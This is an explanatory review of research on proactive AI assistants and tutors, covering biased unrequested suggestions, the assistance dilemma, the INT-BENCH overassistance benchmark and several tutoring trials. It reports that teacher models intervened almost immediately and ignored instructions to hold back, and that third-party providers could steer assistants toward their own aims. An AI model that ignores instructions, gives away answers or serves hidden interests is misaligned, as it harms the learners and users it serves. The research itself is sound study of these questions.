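Kuo and colleagues chose not to record developers' code, file names or full conversations with the AI. This protected the developers and their employers, but it also prevented the researchers from checking whether ProAIDE's suggestions had improved the code.

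### Whose interests a suggestion serves

A user who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon can check the answer against the request. An unrequested suggestion is harder to judge because the user didn't choose the subject. They may not know why the suggestion appeared, what the assistant left out, or whether anyone profits if they accept it.

People already seem wary of this. Some of ProAgent's participants found its price comparisons promotional, and the JetBrains developer compared ProAIDE's offers to advertising. There is no sign that anyone had paid for the comparisons or the offers, but a company that sells an assistant, or sells products through one, has a reason to favour suggestions that make it money.

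Bias can come from outside providers as well as from the company that runs the assistant. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in tests with simulated users that these providers could steer a proactive assistant's help towards their own aims.

Acceptance rates won't reveal biased suggestions, because accepting one looks the same in the data as accepting a good one. Developers could ask users later whether they were glad they had accepted. An assistant could also state why it is making a suggestion and whether anyone paid for it, which would give the user some of what they would have learned by asking.

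## What happens when assistants help learners unasked

Learning is a special case because help with one answer can remove the effort that would have improved later ones. Suppose the trip-planning user is practising Portuguese before flying to Lisbon and stops mid-sentence to try to remember a word. If the assistant supplies it, the user finishes the sentence sooner but loses a chance to practise remembering the word, which they will have to do without help in Lisbon.

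*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested this with 354 people solving fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that would give a solution if they typed "answer?". They then lost access to it without warning, and everyone was given the same three further problems. People who had used the assistant did worse on these and gave up more readily, even though wrong answers carried no penalty.

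Under Horvitz's rule, lost practice counts against helping, even when the learner wants the help. A learner who gratefully accepts a suggestion may still learn less. But without help, a learner may waste time, become frustrated and stop trying. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the problem of balancing giving and withholding help so that students learn as much as possible.

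### Why learners don't ask

Learners are often poor judges of when they need help, so an assistant that avoids the dilemma by helping only on request may help at the wrong times. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes some students who avoid help they need and others who constantly request hints to finish sooner.

Avoiding help can be a reasonable short-term choice. Razzaq and Heffernan point out in *Hints* that guessing is often quicker than reading a hint, especially on multiple-choice questions, and that students may fear the software will penalise them for asking. Other students don't realise they have made a mistake, or can't put their difficulty into words.

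Optional help may miss the people who need it. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) estimates that AI feedback produced small learning gains and that the learners most likely to seek feedback learned more.

Students can learn to ask for help more effectively. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Help Tutor, which gave students feedback on how they used help. Their help-seeking habits improved, and the improvement carried over to new material a month later, after the feedback had stopped. The alternative is for the tutor to offer help unasked, which means it has to decide when.

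### A teacher that may step in once

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, studied how language models make that choice. Their benchmark, INT-BENCH, works like this:

1. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays a student and solves a problem alone, writing out its reasoning.
2. A larger model plays the teacher. It has the correct solution and reads the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it either waits or sends the student a message.
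3. If the teacher sends a message, the student abandons the rest of its original reasoning and continues from that point with the teacher's advice.

The teacher can step in only once per problem. The student has already made a full attempt at each problem alone, so the researchers can tell whether it needed the help. They used 500 problems each from maths, code debugging and brain teasers. Unaided, the student solved 70.4% of the maths problems, 45.2% of the debugging problems and 14.4% of the brain teasers.

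In a second condition, the teacher received the whole attempt and the verdict on the answer before choosing whether and where to step in. These are the averages for four teacher models:

| | Outcome unknown | Outcome known |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the teacher stepped in | 90% | 54% |
| Average point in the student's reasoning | 18% of the way through | 56% of the way through |
| Interventions that repaired a wrong answer | 25.5% | about 31% |
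| Interventions that spoiled a right answer | 5.4% | 1.2% |

The 5.4% understates the risk to a student who is doing well, because most interventions came when the student was heading for a wrong answer anyway. The published rates imply that about 38% came when the student would have succeeded alone, and that help turned roughly one in seven of those right answers into wrong ones.

Teachers that knew the outcome produced a net gain of 30 right answers per 100 interventions, compared with 20 for teachers that didn't. But they intervened much less often, so their net gain per 100 problems was about 16 right answers, compared with about 18 for the others. These per-problem figures assume that the interventions Teo and colleagues had to exclude would have helped equally often. Knowing the outcome mostly helped teachers avoid interrupting the student unnecessarily.

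### Whether uncertainty explains the early help

When the teachers knew the student had succeeded alone, they stepped in less than 3% of the time. So they can hold back, and their tendency to step in must come partly from not knowing how the attempt will end.

But uncertainty is a poor reason to step in early, because the next 50 characters would reduce it and the teacher has only one chance to help. GPT-5.2 still stepped in after an average of 52 characters in the debugging tasks, when the student had barely begun. It also stepped in after the first 300 characters when the researchers showed it 300 at a time, so it was evidently not waiting for a mistake.

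The maths results show what a more patient teacher could do without knowing the outcome. The third column follows from the published rates:

| Teacher | Stepped in when the student would have succeeded | Stepped in when the student would have failed | Average point in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | about 100% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | about 98% | 33% |
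| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | about 94% | 46% |

Gemini caught nearly all the failing attempts and left most of the successful ones alone, so the student's reasoning contained enough evidence to tell them apart, at least for a teacher that had the solution and read far enough.

The teacher also has more chances to speak when the outcome is unknown, because it decides whether to speak after every 50 characters, often more than 20 times, instead of once. This might explain some of DeepSeek's interventions, but not those GPT-5.2 made at the very start.

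General instructions to hold back had no effect on GPT-5.2. In the debugging tasks, Teo and colleagues told it to intervene only if truly necessary, or told it that its goal was to help the student reason independently. It still stepped in every time, after about 50 characters. Replacing the student with a stronger model made no difference either.

### Answers that don't carry over

The teachers often gave too much away in their messages. In one test, the student had to answer after the message without reasoning further. This raised the net gain in debugging from 17 to 24 right answers per 100 interventions, probably because many messages already contained the solution and further reasoning only gave the student a chance to go wrong. But in maths, the student did better when it could keep reasoning.

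Teo and colleagues then gave the student 300 new problems that required the same skills as earlier ones. When the student could see the earlier problem and the teacher's help, its accuracy changed by −2 percentage points in maths, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers, compared with seeing neither. None of these was a significant gain. Seeing only the earlier problem had almost the same effect.

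The simulation is weak evidence about human learning. The simulated student only reads a record of the earlier problem instead of practising a skill, and it can't become bored, discouraged or dependent on its teacher. The simulation can therefore show that a teacher helps too early, but it can't measure the harm described by the assistance dilemma.

### How 50 people helped the same student

Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to play the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers, with the same student reasoning. Each person worked through six puzzles, and only half of the people knew the outcome.

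| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in, outcome unknown | 74% | 94% |
| Average point, outcome unknown | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in, outcome known | 79% | 71% |
| Average point, outcome known | 63% of the way through | 57% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded, outcome unknown | 37% | 72% |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded, outcome known | 40% | 0% |

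In one puzzle, the word BEETROOT turns letter by letter into YOURSELF, and the answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 stepped in before the student had finished copying out BEETROOT and explained what each word sounded like. One human teacher let the student work through a long, mistaken explanation of the letters, then suggested saying the phrase aloud.

People revealed the full solution in 5.4% of their interventions when they didn't know the outcome, compared with 14.2% for the models. They also had reasons to speak that the models apparently lacked. Some who knew the student had succeeded still spoke up to offer praise or point out a faulty step that hadn't affected the answer.

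People may have waited partly because they had to type each message, which models don't have to do. About half of the people had no teaching experience. The student failed 24 of the 30 puzzles when working alone, so frequent help was often justified. The comparison didn't include maths or debugging. Teo and colleagues compared how people and models helped, but not how much the student gained from each.

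### A tutor that can see the page

In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 117 adults who had studied calculus to one of three versions of a tutor based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The learners worked on paper under a phone camera for 35 minutes, solving problems about how fast one quantity changes when another does.

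One version answered typed or dictated questions without seeing the paper. Another could also see the paper when it answered. The proactive version could speak first as well. About every seven seconds, it examined the page and chose one of three actions:

- Point out a clear error and give one hint, without supplying the corrected expression.
- Help with a step on which the learner had made no progress for two minutes.
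- Wait, which was the default.

The software didn't treat a pause alone as a sign that the learner was stuck. It also blocked unrequested messages for 45 seconds after either side sent a message.

The tutor chose to wait after 96% of its 5,047 checks. It checked so often that this percentage exaggerates how much more restrained it was than the teachers in INT-BENCH. It delivered 167 unrequested messages, or about two for every three problems. The tutor differed more from those teachers in what prompted it to speak, since 157 of the 167 messages pointed out an error it had found on the page. Specific rules about evidence may therefore work better than telling a model to intervene only when necessary, though the two studies used different models.

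Learners took a nine-question test before and after the session, without help:

| Version | Learners | Before | After | After, adjusted for starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions, can't see the paper | 40 | 2.98 | 4.40 | 4.68 |
| Answers questions, sees the paper | 37 | 3.70 | 4.49 | 4.22 |
| Sees the paper and may speak first | 40 | 3.38 | 4.90 | 4.88 |

The differences between versions could easily be due to chance. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm. Every group had a tutor, so the study can't separate the effect of tutoring from that of practice.

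Proactive help may do more for weaker learners. Kotalwar and colleagues estimate that the proactive version was 1.08 points ahead of the other version that could see the paper among people who started with a score of 1, but only 0.20 ahead among those who started with 6. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) found a similar pattern when human tutors worked alongside an AI tutor. Neither pattern was statistically significant, so the idea needs a larger trial. Kotalwar and colleagues estimate that their trial would have needed about 330 people.

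Learners liked the unrequested help. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who received it rated it 5.5 on average for supporting their progress and 2.5 for interrupting their work. Twelve people in the proactive group wanted the tutor to step in more, and 11 of them had already received unrequested messages. One person wanted unrequested help only with mistakes and didn't want the tutor to volunteer the next step.

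These ratings exclude 52 people who dropped out while setting up the camera. They are also weak evidence about learning, since the group that welcomed the extra help didn't clearly learn more from it. Kotalwar and colleagues cite Otmani and colleagues' study of video lessons, which also found no significant difference in learning, though learners felt more in control when the AI mentor waited for them to ask.

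### Responding to errors or to predicted need

Two older trials did find differences in learning, but in opposite directions. Razzaq and Heffernan had 72 pupils aged 12 to 14 practise algebra with software that gave a hint either after every wrong answer or only on request. Each pupil was meant to use both versions, and 61 did. Their test scores rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points with hints on request and 4.1 with automatic ones.

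The advantage came mainly from pupils who asked for many hints. Those who asked for few did about equally well either way. Maths ability made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the idea that weaker learners benefit most from unrequested help. However, the pupils were used to asking for hints and the experiment lasted only one class period, so the automatic version may have done worse because it was unfamiliar.

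Maniktala and colleagues used a more selective trigger for unrequested hints with 123 undergraduates learning to write logic proofs. Before each step, software trained on earlier students' work predicted whether the student was about to waste effort. One quick, unhelpful step counted as a reasonable guess, but a series of them, or one slow, unhelpful step, counted as a sign that the student needed help. The hint was a statement to aim for, and the student still had to work out how to derive it. A control group received hints only on request.

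On a later test without hints, students who had received unrequested hints took 18 minutes on average, compared with 29 for the control group. They also wrote shorter proofs, but the evidence for this is weaker. The reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

The first group received 34 hints each on average and the control group 14, so the benefit may have come from extra help as well as better timing. In earlier classes that received hints at random moments, students who got more unrequested hints took longer on the test. That could mean badly timed hints do harm, but students who struggle also take more steps, which gives the software more chances to offer a hint.

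The difference in what triggered the hints is a plausible reason for the trials' opposite results, but the trials also differ in student age, subject and length, so it may not be the explanation. Hinting after every error treats a slip like a misunderstanding and leaves the pupil no chance to find the mistake. GPT-5.2 in INT-BENCH intervened even earlier, before any error. The simulation counted many of those interventions as successes because the next answer was right, whereas both trials measured what students could do after the hints stopped.

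The logic students who received unrequested help took longer to ask for more. They typically worked on a step for 44 seconds before requesting a hint, compared with 21 seconds in the control group.
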